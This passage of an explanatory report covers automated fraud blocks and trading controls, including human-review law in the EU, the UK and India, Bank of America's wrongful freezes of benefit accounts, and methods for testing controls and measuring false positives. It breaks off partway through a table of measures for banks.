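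Courts in Amsterdam have considered human review of suspected fraud more directly, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after accusing them of fraud. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the lower court accepted Uber's account that a specialist team investigated each case and that two employees had to agree. In April 2023 the court of appeal disagreed. On the facts, it found the reviews to be little more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. It treated one driver's case differently because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made real human involvement plausible, according to the law firm BDK Advokati.

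Temporary measures can count too. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, including temporary ones for suspected fraud, according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Uber replied that such suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (BHRRC). This matters for a bank that freezes accounts automatically and has someone look at them the next morning, because losing a bank account for a night can also be serious.

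### The new British rules

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In judging this, a firm must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Scoring customers for fraud is usually a form of profiling.

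The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance in March. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should:

- look at the case before the decision takes effect
- consider the relevant data
- understand the system's limits
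- have the authority to change the outcome.

These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the firm should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system does not count as human involvement in its decisions. However, when a system automatically applies a simple rule that a person has already set, the ICO does not regard the result as the system's decision. The provisions therefore cover a model that evaluates the customer's behaviour, but may not cover a fixed ban on one type of payment card.

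The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final guidance later in 2026. Until it replaces the draft, banks have some room to argue about the details, but the broad tests resemble what the Amsterdam appeal court looked for.

Firms' own accounts of their oversight don't help much in applying these tests. In a government survey of organisations that use AI, 84% said they check its output and 67% said they check it significantly, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), but neither figure shows how often a check changes anything.

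### Exceptions for fraud prevention

The GDPR allows a solely automated decision in three situations: when it is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Recital 71, an explanatory passage in the regulation, gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise. The recital doesn't authorise anything itself, so a bank needs to identify a law that does.

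A bank might instead argue that its contract with the customer makes automatic blocking necessary. This is more convincing for a short hold on an instant payment at 3 a.m. than for a month-long freeze, which gives an analyst plenty of time to review the case. Even where an exception applies, the customer must be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Britain now regulates automated decisions less strictly. The ICO describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a legal blog. A British bank may freeze an account automatically if it tells the customer about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a person review it. But much stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The bank also cannot rely on "recognised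 legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes for which firms do not have to weigh the effect on the individual.

The British act lets an authority withhold these safeguards to avoid prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime, provided that a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. But that exemption is in the part of the act that covers law enforcement bodies, so an ordinary bank can't use it just because it is trying to stop a crime.

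The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. According to Digital Policy Alert, the EU's member governments adopted amendments on 29 June 2026 to simplify how the act is implemented, and the exception appears to remain in place. The exception depends on the system's purpose, so a bank that reused its fraud model to decide who gets a loan could lose it. The GDPR still applies to fraud models, so a freeze that one produces can be unlawful if no analyst with real authority looks at the case first and none of the GDPR's exceptions applies.

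## Limiting and repairing the harm of a wrongful block

Even careful reviewers will block some honest customers. The harm depends on how much of a customer's money the bank blocks and for how long. A bank can reduce both by choosing the mildest restriction that would stop the suspected fraud, and by setting up a working way to restore access before it restricts anyone.

### From an identity check to a closed account

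The table lists the main restrictions from mildest to most severe. The last column gives suggestions, some of which are stricter than the law requires.

| Restriction | What it can prevent | What an honest customer loses | What should come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra identity check | A thief using a stolen card or password | A minute, or the purchase if the check fails | A raised fraud score, with no human review |
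| Hold on one payment | A theft or scam before the money leaves | Time, and sometimes a deal with a deadline | A specific reason to doubt the payment, and an analyst's decision before the hold runs out |
| Hold on a disputed sum | Stolen money moving on from the account that received it | The use of that sum | A report from the victim's bank or a link to a known fraud, and an analyst within a day |
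| Freeze | A thief emptying the account, or repeated use of it for stolen money | All the money in the account, and often wages that arrive later | Evidence that the whole account is unsafe, and an analyst beforehand, or within hours if a thief is active |
| Closure | Long-term misuse by the customer | The account, and perhaps the chance to open one elsewhere | A finished investigation, the customer's reply and a senior manager's decision |

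A bank can usually leave an identity check to software, because a customer who passes it loses almost nothing. The check is no help against a scam, since the victim will pass it. It also shuts out honest customers who have lost their phones, so they need another way to prove who they are.

Holding a disputed sum is mainly useful against money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Some mules work for the thieves, while others don't know the money is stolen. For example, a woman might sell a bicycle to a buyer who pays her with stolen money.

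Suppose a customer has £3,000 in her account, of which £400 came from a theft. Holding the £400 leaves her £2,600 for rent and food. Freezing the whole account would protect no more of the victim's money. Its only extra benefit is stopping any other stolen money from passing through before an analyst reviews the case. If a real mule would pass on another £2,000 before the review, and a freeze does £300 more harm to an honest customer than a hold, the freeze is worthwhile if the chance that she is a mule is above 300/2,300, or 13%. But the bank could instead hold each suspicious new deposit as it arrives. If that cuts the extra loss from a mule to £200, the threshold for a freeze rises to 300/500, or 60%.

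A freeze makes more sense when a thief has taken over an account and is emptying it. Even then, if the thief has only the password, the bank may be able to lock online access and leave the customer's card working.

Because a hold or freeze has already stopped the money from moving, the bank loses little by finishing its investigation before closing the account. Closing the account doesn't settle who owns the balance, which the bank should return unless it has a legal reason to keep it.

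### How Bank of America froze benefit accounts automatically

In 2020, Bank of America had contracts with 12 US states to pay unemployment benefits onto prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported a transaction they had not made, the law required the bank to investigate. Until late September 2020, staff could compare the transaction's location with where the cardholder lived, look at cash machine footage, or contact the cardholder, according to the *Consent Order* (2022) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. The bank agreed to the order without admitting or denying the CFPB's findings.

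Reports of theft surged that summer. On 28 September, the bank began running them through an automated filter with three indicators. The order does not name the indicators, but the CFPB called them "a simple set of flags" in its announcement, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. If a report met any one indicator, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred, refused a refund and froze the account. Somebody who reported a theft of $500 could lose the $500 for good and be locked out of the rest of their money for months. The bank also rejected new benefit payments into frozen accounts.

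The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying which accounts were fraudulent would take a detailed review of each one, "which given the volume, is unmanageable." The bank also ran the filter on more than 11,000 California claims it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

For two months, a fault stopped the filter from freezing the accounts it flagged. After discovering the fault, the bank froze most of those accounts on about 17 December. By then the claims were two to ten weeks old, so it is hard to see why the freezes could not wait for a review.

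### Why customers could not get their money back

In California, the bank's letters refusing a refund did not mention that it had frozen the account. Starting in December, it sent a separate letter about the freeze, several days late, and it never told some customers at all. Customers who phoned spent hours on hold, and some agents wrongly told them that the state had ordered the freeze.

The bank generally required Californians to prove their identity to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD) instead of to the bank. In July 2020, the EDD had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, or roughly one call per employee every 30 seconds of a 40-hour week. In August it answered and resolved 1% of its calls. The CFPB found that the bank knew or should have known that the EDD could not cope, since the two had met dozens of times that summer. The bank did not tell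 the EDD about the filter before switching it on.

Until March 2021, the only exception was for customers whose complaints of hardship reached the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, so human review was available mostly to people who had such help.

On 18 March 2021, the bank began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts. A block also stopped all transactions, but the customer could have it lifted by proving their identity directly to the bank. This was a much better design, and the bank could have used it from the start. The bank kept using the filter until 8 June.

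The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank had wrongly denied based on the filter alone. Customers went weeks or months without their benefits. Some missed utility payments, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of a car.

### The bank's defence, the penalties and the redress

The bank did face fraud on a very large scale. In January 2021, the EDD said it had paid at least $11 billion on fraudulent claims and was investigating another $19 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bank of America must provide more proof of fraud*. The CFPB acknowledged that many criminals already receiving benefits filed false reports of theft to get more money. A spokesman said the bank's main goal had always been to make sure legitimate recipients could get their benefits.

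In June 2021, a federal judge ordered the bank to stop freezing Californian accounts based on the filter alone, to investigate claims fully and to explain refusals in writing. The bank had negotiated terms that spared it from unfreezing thousands of claims that it or the police had found fraudulent. At an earlier hearing, the judge had said the bank seemed to have violated people's rights by responding poorly to the crisis.

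The surge justifies some quick restrictions. A bank with too few investigators could reasonably have blocked suspicious cards until their owners proved who they were. This would have stopped many impostors, though not a genuine claimant who lied about a theft. Such a lie justifies refusing a refund but not cutting the claimant off from future benefits, and the filter combined these two decisions.

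In July 2022, the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). The fines total $225 million, or about $1,200 for each wrongly refused claim, not counting any redress.

The bank had to repay the money it had wrongly refused and add a lump sum for the harm caused by the time each account stayed frozen or blocked. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB expected the total redress to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Its order also bars the bank from freezing these benefit accounts, or rejecting claims, solely because of an automated filter. Californians can now try to prove their identity at a branch.

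The OCC ended its order in June 2026, as Hill reported in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (2026). The OCC (2026) explains that it ends an order when the bank has complied, when the remaining requirements are outdated, or when a new order replaces them. The termination therefore doesn't necessarily mean the bank fixed everything. The CFPB's order lasts until at least July 2027 under its terms, unless the CFPB ends it early.

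### Time limits in the US, Britain and the EU

Most countries set firmer deadlines for dealing with stolen money than for releasing money a bank has frozen. The table summarises the main rules for consumers.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaying an outgoing payment | No general federal time limit for fraud holds | Up to four business days, with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud | No similar extension, but the bank may refuse the payment |
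| Telling the customer | Depends largely on the account agreement | By the end of the next business day, with the reason | By the end of the next business day after a refusal, with the reason if possible |
| Refunding a reported theft | Within 10 business days, or a provisional credit while the bank investigates | By the end of the next business day, unless the bank suspects the customer of fraud and reports it | Same as in the UK |
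| Closing an account | No general federal notice period | 90 days for contracts made since 28 April 2026, usually two months for older ones | Usually two months |

In the US, a bank can give a customer "provisional credit" by putting the disputed money back while it investigates. According to the CFPB, a bank that does this within 10 business days can take up to 45 calendar days to finish. The limit is 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, transfers from abroad and new accounts, but not for cash machine withdrawals. If the bank finds no error, it can take the credit back. Provisional credit protects honest customers from the delay but exposes the bank to customers who spend the money and disappear.

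Provisional credit would not help a customer whose money the bank has frozen on suspicion of fraud. Federal rules require a bank to give a theft victim an answer or a credit within 10 business days, but they set no equivalent deadline for resolving a freeze. CBS News' *What happens if your bank account is frozen by mistake?* reports that some mistaken freezes end in a day or two, while others last for weeks.

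In Britain and the EU, a bank that blocks a card or online access for security reasons must generally tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It must lift the block or replace the card once the reason no longer applies. These rules come from the EU's second Payment Services Directive, which Britain copied into its own law before leaving the EU. Disputes can still be long, because the bank decides when its reason has ended. Separate law on automated decisions may also entitle the customer to a human review.

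Britain's newer closure rules require 90 days' notice and an explanation specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. Both requirements have exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. In the EU, banks must offer a basic account to people who might otherwise have none, and can close it only for reasons listed in law. EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace the payments directive, so some of these rules will change once it applies.

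### India's deadline for ending a hold

In August 2026, India's Supreme Court ordered the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, to write a standard procedure for holds on suspected mule accounts. The RBI published a draft in September. According to the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026), the main idea was to freeze only the disputed money and leave the customer the rest. Mint's *RBI proposes 60-day limit on bank account holds in cyber fraud cases* reported that the draft would still let banks freeze a whole account in exceptional circumstances, but only as a last resort.

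The RBI issued the final rule on 27 November. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, or earlier if a bank chooses, and covers six categories of bank, from large commercial banks to urban co-operatives, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Sets July 1, 2027, Effective Date for Money-Mule Hold Directions* (2026).

| Step | September draft | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank may hold | The disputed sum, or the whole account as a last resort | The disputed sum or the whole account, with senior approval |
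| Time for the customer to explain | 20 days | 7 days |
| Time for the bank to decide after a reply | 10 days | 7 days |
| If the police or a court give no instruction | Release on the 31st day after the bank refers the case | Same, but only if the bank's own further checks satisfy it |
| Overall limit without official instructions | 60 days | None if the bank remains unsatisfied |

The RBI has therefore kept the preference for smaller holds but worded it less strictly. In the final rule, it tells banks to avoid "mechanical application of hold at account level", as quoted in webindia123's *RBI issues new norms for payment banks to tackle money mule accounts* (2026). That phrase seems to rule out a filter like Bank of America's. The rule requires a high degree of suspicion for a freeze but doesn't specify how much evidence that takes.

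Under the final rule, the longest wait for a decision falls from 10 days to 7 for an honest customer who replies the same day. If everyone uses the full time and the bank's checks find nothing, the hold ends after about 45 days instead of 60. But a customer who is in hospital or travelling has only a week to send documents. After that, the bank must continue the hold and report the case to the police, according to Mint's *RBI issues new rules for banks to freeze suspicious accounts*. Mint also reports that the bank can continue the hold past the 31st day if its checks do not satisfy it, which makes the final rule weaker for a customer the bank does not believe.

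How quickly a bank can repair a wrongful block depends partly on its staff. Gupta (2026), in *The Power to Freeze Money, and the Governance to Wield It*, doubts that small co-operative banks can freeze accounts as fairly as large banks with fraud desks that run all night. She contrasts India with Singapore, where the police order banks to restrict the accounts of people whom they believe scammers are deceiving. This gives the customer a decision-maker outside the bank, but it could be too slow for stolen money that leaves within minutes. A short hold by the bank, followed by an outside decision on any longer one, would combine speed with independent judgment.

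### Why a bank may be unable to give its reason

Fraud prevention mostly protects customers from thieves, so talking to the customer is often the best way to check a payment. Anti-money-laundering law is meant to stop criminals from using banks to hide where their money came from. In a money-laundering case, the customer may be the suspect, and a phone call could prompt them to move the money or destroy evidence.

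FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, says in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that American banks must understand how each customer normally uses their account, keep monitoring the account, and report suspicious transactions. A bank may not tell the customer that it has filed such a report. Britain and the EU have similar bans, and in Britain "tipping off" a suspect can be a crime.

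An American bank that reports suspicious activity generally doesn't have to freeze or close the account. In Britain, a bank that wants legal protection before it carries out a suspicious transaction can ask the authorities for consent. The authorities have seven working days to reply, and if they refuse, the bank may have to wait another 31 days, which a court can extend. An honest customer may hear almost nothing for over a month, even if the bank is following the law.

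If a bank explained every fraud hold in detail except those involving a suspicious activity report, customers could work out what a refusal to explain meant. Many banks probably use vague letters for this reason. A better standard letter would state what the bank has restricted, ask about the source and purpose of the money, and give a date for the next decision. The bank could send it in every case without mentioning whether a report exists. Staff should also record the real reason internally so that a reviewer or court can check that the secrecy was justified.

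*Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026) reports a lawsuit by Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego. Horn alleges that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 in it, that he still could not get the money 18 months later, and that this almost ruined his business. These are allegations rather than court findings, and the bank may have reasons it cannot disclose. If the allegations are true, the length of the freeze is harder to defend than the lack of an explanation, because confidentiality can prevent a bank from telling a customer why it acted but does not in itself justify keeping the money indefinitely.

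Banks also face penalties for blocking too little. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America, and the bank admitted to FinCEN that it had violated anti-money-laundering law. Law360 Pulse's *BofA's $1.2B Compliance Failure Puts Board In Spotlight* reports that in 2022, compliance staff wanted to close the suspicious accounts of a large online car auction customer after more than 100 fraud complaints. The new penalties are over five times those for the wrongful freezes. The cases differ too much for a direct comparison, but a bank that looked only at the fines might decide that freezing too many accounts is less risky than freezing too few.

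### A procedure for restoring access

A bank should work out how many customers it can help before it decides how many accounts to freeze. Suppose it freezes 2,000 accounts in a week, 60% of the customers call, and each call takes 20 minutes. The calls take 400 hours, so the bank needs about 14 people who each spend 30 hours a week on the phone. With five people, it could handle 450 calls, so it should freeze no more than about 750 accounts a week and use milder restrictions for the rest.

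Suppose a model freezes a customer's account holding £2,600 at 6 p.m. on a Friday, and her rent is due on Monday. The bank should notify her at once by text and in the app, and follow up by letter if she may not see either. The notice should include what the bank has stopped, what she can still use, which documents would help, how to reach someone who can act, and, wherever the law allows, the reason for the freeze. She should be able to reply online, by phone or at a branch, because a thief may have taken over her phone or email.

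**Money for essentials.** After blocking a customer's account, the bank can still let her rent go through if she has paid the same landlord at the same account for two years, since a thief gains nothing by paying it. It can also let her withdraw, say, £100 for food after checking her identity in person. If the bank suspects her of being a money mule, this money should come from the undisputed part of her balance. Where a court order or money-laundering law forbids a payment, the bank may need permission first and should ask for it the same day.

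An analyst should look at the case by Saturday afternoon and decide within two working days of the customer's reply. After seven days, the freeze should end automatically unless the law requires it to continue or a senior manager records specific evidence for continuing it. Automatic release will let some fraud through. The bank can limit this by replacing the freeze with a hold on the disputed sum and continuing to check new deposits, which still gives the customer back most of her money.

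If a customer appeals a block, someone who did not make the original decision should examine the case. This reviewer needs the customer's documents and the power to release the money without the first analyst's agreement. Appealing should be just as easy for customers who have no lawyer or journalist to call. In Britain, customers can also take an unresolved complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

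When the bank finds that it wrongly froze a customer's account, it should refund its fees, pay interest, and cover late-payment charges without making the customer file a claim. It could add a fixed sum for each day of the freeze and consider larger losses individually, much as the CFPB's order required. At £20 a day, 100 wrongful freezes of 10 days each would cost £20,000. The payments would also give the bank a financial reason to finish its reviews quickly.

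The bank has to correct the record that caused the block, such as an old address, a mistaken link to another customer, or a fraud warning in a database that other banks use. In Britain, a warning can stay for six years in the database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. The bank should remove the mistaken warning and tell any bank that received it, or the customer may be unable to open an account elsewhere. It should also mark the case as legitimate in its fraud model's training data.

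A faulty rule or record may also have affected people who never appealed. When an appeal reveals such a fault, a bank should search for everyone it affected and release their money without waiting for them to call. Bank of America took back refunds it had already paid on more than 11,000 claims, and until at least December 2021 it did not correct them unless a customer asked it to reconsider.

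## Testing the safeguards and measuring both kinds of error

To find out whether its trading limits or fraud blocks are set well, a firm has to test them and count the mistakes. A trading firm can do much of this in advance, using orders it already knows to be good or bad. Testing is harder for a bank, because it usually cannot find out whether a payment it blocked was legitimate.

### Trying out a trading program

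In a simulation, a trading program receives recorded or invented market data and sends its orders to a pretend exchange. RTS 6, the European Commission's standard for algorithmic trading, requires firms to test on systems separate from those used for live trading. They must check that the program does nothing unintended and that, in a stressed market, it keeps working or can be switched off.

Recorded prices do not react to the program's own orders. If a faulty program buys a million shares in a replay of last Tuesday's trading, the price stays where it was, although a real purchase of that size would have pushed it up. A simulation can therefore show that a program buys too much, but it tends to understate the cost.

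The PRA expects people who did not write the code to test it, and to record any material differences between the test system and the live one. For example, if the test system always has a price for every stock, tests on it will not show what a value limit does when a price is missing.

Article 10 of RTS 6 also requires a stress test every year, at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test can be too easy after a quiet period. If a firm handled a million messages in its busiest minute during a crash in March, but no more than 300,000 a minute from May to November, a test in November has to reach only 600,000 a minute. Using double the firm's highest figure ever would be safer. The test covers the firm's controls as well as its trading programs, so it should show whether limits still block orders and alerts still arrive on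 time under the extra load.

The next step is to trade with small amounts of real money. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits in advance on a new program's orders, its positions, and the number of instruments and exchanges it uses. Small pilot trades are good at finding faults that affect many orders. If Knight Capital had sent 20 pilot orders of the affected type, each equally likely to reach any of its eight servers, there would have been a 93% chance of at least one reaching the server with the old code. But 20 pilot orders have only a 2% chance of revealing a fault that affects one order in 1,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 orders.

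### Sending a bad order through every system

Citigroup tested its systems one at a time, so its tests could miss faults in the links between them. A better test sends a deliberately bad order from the trader's screen through to a simulated exchange. The PRA expects firms to keep an inventory that shows where each control sits, which other controls it depends on, its current setting and who can change it. This inventory contains most of the information a firm needs to plan such a test.

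Testers should send bad orders through the system, including one that is ten times too large, one with no price, an exact duplicate, and several hundred that are each just below the limit. If the first control stops an order, the later controls go untested. The testers should then switch off that control, on the test system only, and send the order again. They should repeat this until each control that should catch the order has done so on its own.

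Testers should also send legitimate but unusual orders, such as a very large sale on a day when an index changes its members, or both halves of a linked trade. Otherwise, a control that blocked every order would get a perfect score.

Kill switches also need the timed drills mentioned earlier. It helps to time each step separately: from the alert to the decision, from the decision to the exchange's last confirmation, and from there until the firm knows its positions. If these take 90 seconds, 2 seconds and 10 minutes, faster cancellation software would help very little. A drill on real orders could cancel a hedge, so the firm should use small test orders priced too far from the market to trade. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should take place while the person who normally makes the decision is away.

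ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after changing the trading program, a limit, or the logic of a kill switch. The PRA adds that a firm should not split a large change into several small ones so that each gets a lighter test.

### What the FCA found at ten trading firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had not defined who was responsible for them. Many ran the controls on an internal server so that an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. They also introduced new programs with small pilot trades that staff examined closely.

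Testing varied much more from firm to firm. Some firms put a lot of expertise into simulation and added each new market crisis to their test data soon afterward. Others used simple tests that covered few market conditions, or tested without written procedures. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations, although the trading firm remains fully responsible for testing under RTS 6.

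Compliance staff at some firms challenged developers on how an algorithm would behave in the market. At other firms, they knew too little about the technology to do this, and some had a weak understanding of the controls. An independent check has little value if the reviewer cannot judge the developers' answers.

The finding that all ten firms had adequate controls is reassuring but limited, because the FCA based its review on the firms' self-assessments and other documents, a data request and meetings. It does not describe sending any test orders. It asked two of the firms for attestations, formal confirmations that they are making progress, according to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). By September 2025, it had made no further data requests for this review.

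### Why blocked payments hide a model's mistakes

Suppose a fraud model passes 990,000 payments and blocks 10,000. Customers later report 500 of the passed payments as fraudulent, so the model was right on 99.95% of payments with a known outcome. But if 7,000 of the blocked payments were legitimate, the model made 7,500 mistakes, 15 times as many as the known outcomes show. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier.

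Selective labels can also make a worse system look better. If the bank blocks another 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, the number of known mistakes falls from 500 to 400. But the bank has also blocked 9,900 more legitimate payments, which that number doesn't include.

Blocked payments with unknown outcomes can outnumber approved payments with known ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud system at eBay on 2.06 million approved payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. They used newer fraud scores to guess which blocks were right, but warned against treating those guesses as the truth. Another system, *SR-Fraud* (2026), was tested on 16,140 payments that earlier checks had already allowed, so the test cannot show how many honest customers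 those checks turned away.

The gap also affects the next model. If a bank blocks every payment by one gang and trains its next model only on payments that went through, the training data will contain no examples of that gang's fraud. The new model may then lose the ability to detect it, according to PyData's summary of a 2018 talk about Stripe.

### Releasing a small random sample

The most direct remedy is to let a random sample of blocked payments through and see which prove fraudulent. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, another 2018 talk about Stripe. A model would block 100,000 payments, but the company lets 5% of them through, and 4,000 of those 5,000 prove fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that the model flagged, so the model flagged about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 honest ones. If it also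 missed 10,000 fraudulent payments, it caught about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

A bank could run a smaller version on blocked card payments below £50. It releases 1,000 at random, waits for disputes, and finds that 700 were honest. About 70% of such blocks were therefore wrong. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 67% and 73%. Releasing only 100 payments would give a margin of about 9 points.

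If the average payment is £30, the 300 frauds cost £9,000, but avoiding 700 wrongful blocks at £20 each saves £14,000. The experiment saves £5,000 overall because the bank had been blocking too many small payments. At these costs, blocking is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 20/(20 + 30), or 40%, and only 30% of these payments were fraudulent. For a £500 payment, the threshold is 3.8%, so a bank could reasonably block such payments even if 70% of them were legitimate.

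Releasing every blocked payment with the same probability uses much of the budget on obvious frauds. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the decision threshold and very few with the highest scores. A payment released with a one-in-five chance then counts as five in the results. Very low probabilities can make the estimate unstable, because a single payment released with a one-in-10,000 chance counts as 10,000. Stripe's early estimates fluctuated for this reason. Repeated attempts with the same card are not independent, so the bank should release or block the whole session.

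### Limits of the experiment

In this experiment, the bank knowingly lets some thefts happen. Even if it refunds a victim in full, she may have to notice the theft, report it and wait for a new card. The bank should therefore contact the cardholder after each release and refund any fraud without requiring a formal claim. It should exclude from the experiment scams in which the customer might bear part of the loss, accounts that a thief already controls, and any payment the law forbids. It should probably exclude vulnerable customers too, though the result will then not apply to them. *Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022), a paper from Meta, notes that product or regulatory constraints often rule out such experiments.

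The result may not hold for large payments either. Thieves may use small purchases to test a card and large ones to make money, while an honest customer's large payment can look suspicious because it is rare. The share of blocks that are wrong could therefore be higher or lower than 70%, but releasing £10,000 payments to measure it would be reckless.

The bank can thoroughly investigate a random sample of blocked payments, using analysts who cannot see the model's decision. *Distance from the Truth* (2026) recommends keeping "unresolved" as a separate result. If analysts find that 60 of 100 blocked payments were honest, 25 were fraudulent and 15 are unresolved, the share of wrong blocks in the sample is between 60% and 75%. Counting the unresolved cases as fraud would make the model look better than the evidence supports.

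Tocker's alternative is to estimate the share of fraud among blocked payments by matching each one with similar payments that went through. On a public set of card payments, the best method's estimate for 100 blocked payments was off by about 3 percentage points on average. But in simulations where the fraud pattern did not fit the model's assumptions, most methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true share only about 75% of the time. Matching is also least reliable for payments with the highest scores, because the bank has let through hardly any similar ones.

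### Late reports and changing fraud

Stripe waited 60 days for disputes before using a payment's outcome, but a payment that nobody has disputed by then may still be fraudulent. For this reason, *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) treats cases without confirmed fraud as unlabelled. If victims in the release experiment never report a tenth of the frauds, the total is about 333 rather than the 300 known, and the share of wrong blocks falls from 70% to 67%.

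Missing reports can distort the figures much more than this. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detection method flagged 466 accounts, of which only 81 were known frauds, so 17% of its flags seemed right. The researchers then checked 20 of the other 385 accounts. The platform had deactivated all 20, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud, so they estimated that at least 87% of the flags were right. That estimate could be too high, because the platform may have deactivated some honest users, but 17% was clearly far too low.

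Waiting for more fraud reports makes the evidence more complete but also older, and fraud can change quickly. Qu and colleagues tested eBay's existing model at a setting that caught 80% of fraud by value. About 61% of the money it flagged in April 2026 was fraudulent, but only 19% was in May. For every $100 of fraud it caught, the honest payments it flagged rose from about $63 to $419. A bank that set its threshold using April's results would have badly underestimated the harm to honest customers in May.

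Deng proved that old outcomes cannot guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast it can change. In tests on past online purchases, with a limit of 2% fraud among automatically approved payments, the evidence supported automating 84% of decisions if the error rate was assumed to stay constant. Assuming it could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day cut this to 5%. Auditing 10% of payments led to less total work for analysts than auditing 5% or 30%. Auditing only 5% provided less fresh evidence, which left more payments for manual review, while auditing 30% took up the time that automation had saved.

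A sensible compromise is to run a small release experiment continuously instead of a large one each year. The bank should also watch for faster signs of change, such as a sudden rise in blocks or in customers who pass an identity check after a block. These signs do not measure the error rate, but the bank can use them to decide when to investigate.

### Errors that fall more heavily on some customers

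An average error rate can hide a group of customers whom the system treats much worse. Suppose a bank blocks 600 of the 20,000 honest payments made by new customers and 700 of the 700,000 made by established customers. It blocks 3% of new customers' honest payments and 0.1% of established customers', so an honest payment by a new customer is 30 times as likely to be blocked. Comparing the share of blocks that are wrong would hide this difference. If the bank blocks 1,000 payments in total from each group, 60% of the blocks on new customers are wrong, compared with 70% for established customers, so new customers seem to be treated better.

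The best recent evidence, though indirect, comes from the eBay study. In instructions for an AI model, Qu and colleagues described buyers returning after a long absence as "historically over-blocked" and noted a high block rate for new accounts. They did not publish error rates for either group, so the size of the problem is unknown. A high block rate alone does not prove unfairness, because new accounts may also commit more fraud. The bank application data described earlier does show a gap in error rates between older and younger applicants, but it is artificial.

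Companies sometimes check for unequal treatment without knowing which blocks were wrong. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) tested a system that verified payment cards on customers' phones. The system blocked 4,862 payments in three months, but the app's operator did not share data on false positives. The researchers instead compared phones and found that the check ran at similar average speeds for customers who passed and customers who were blocked. This suggests that slow phones were not a major cause of blocks, but honest customers with slow phones could still have been wrongly blocked more often than others.

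Random release can directly measure the share of honest payments in each group if the bank samples enough of them. A sample of 1,000 might include only 20 payments from customers over 80, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points if 70% were honest. The bank should either sample more from small groups, and correct for this when calculating the overall rate, or combine several months of results.

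### A short set of measures

Fraud teams often sum up a model with its AUC, the chance that it gives a random fraud a higher score than a random honest payment. Measures of what happened to orders, customers and money are more useful, because choosing by AUC can lead to the wrong model. In Zeimarani and colleagues' simulation, a model that ignored payment amounts had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.941 for the full model. But under one of the queue-aware rules, victims lost 27% of the money with the model that ignored amounts and 21% with the full model.

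For trading, four are enough to start with.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Good orders refused | Blocked orders that the trader or customer really intended | Traders may split or abandon a blocked order without reporting it |
| Bad orders let through | Real mistakes, plus test orders that should have failed | A year with few mistakes can make weak limits look strong |
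| Time to stop | Time from the first bad order to the last confirmed cancellation | Staff respond faster in a drill they expect |
| Loss at the stop | Cost of closing unwanted positions and replacing lost hedges | A lucky price move can turn a serious failure into a profit |

The firm should also record its largest unwanted position, because its controls can fail even when it makes money. For example, a runaway program might buy $500 million of shares whose price then happens to rise.

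A bank needs a different set.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
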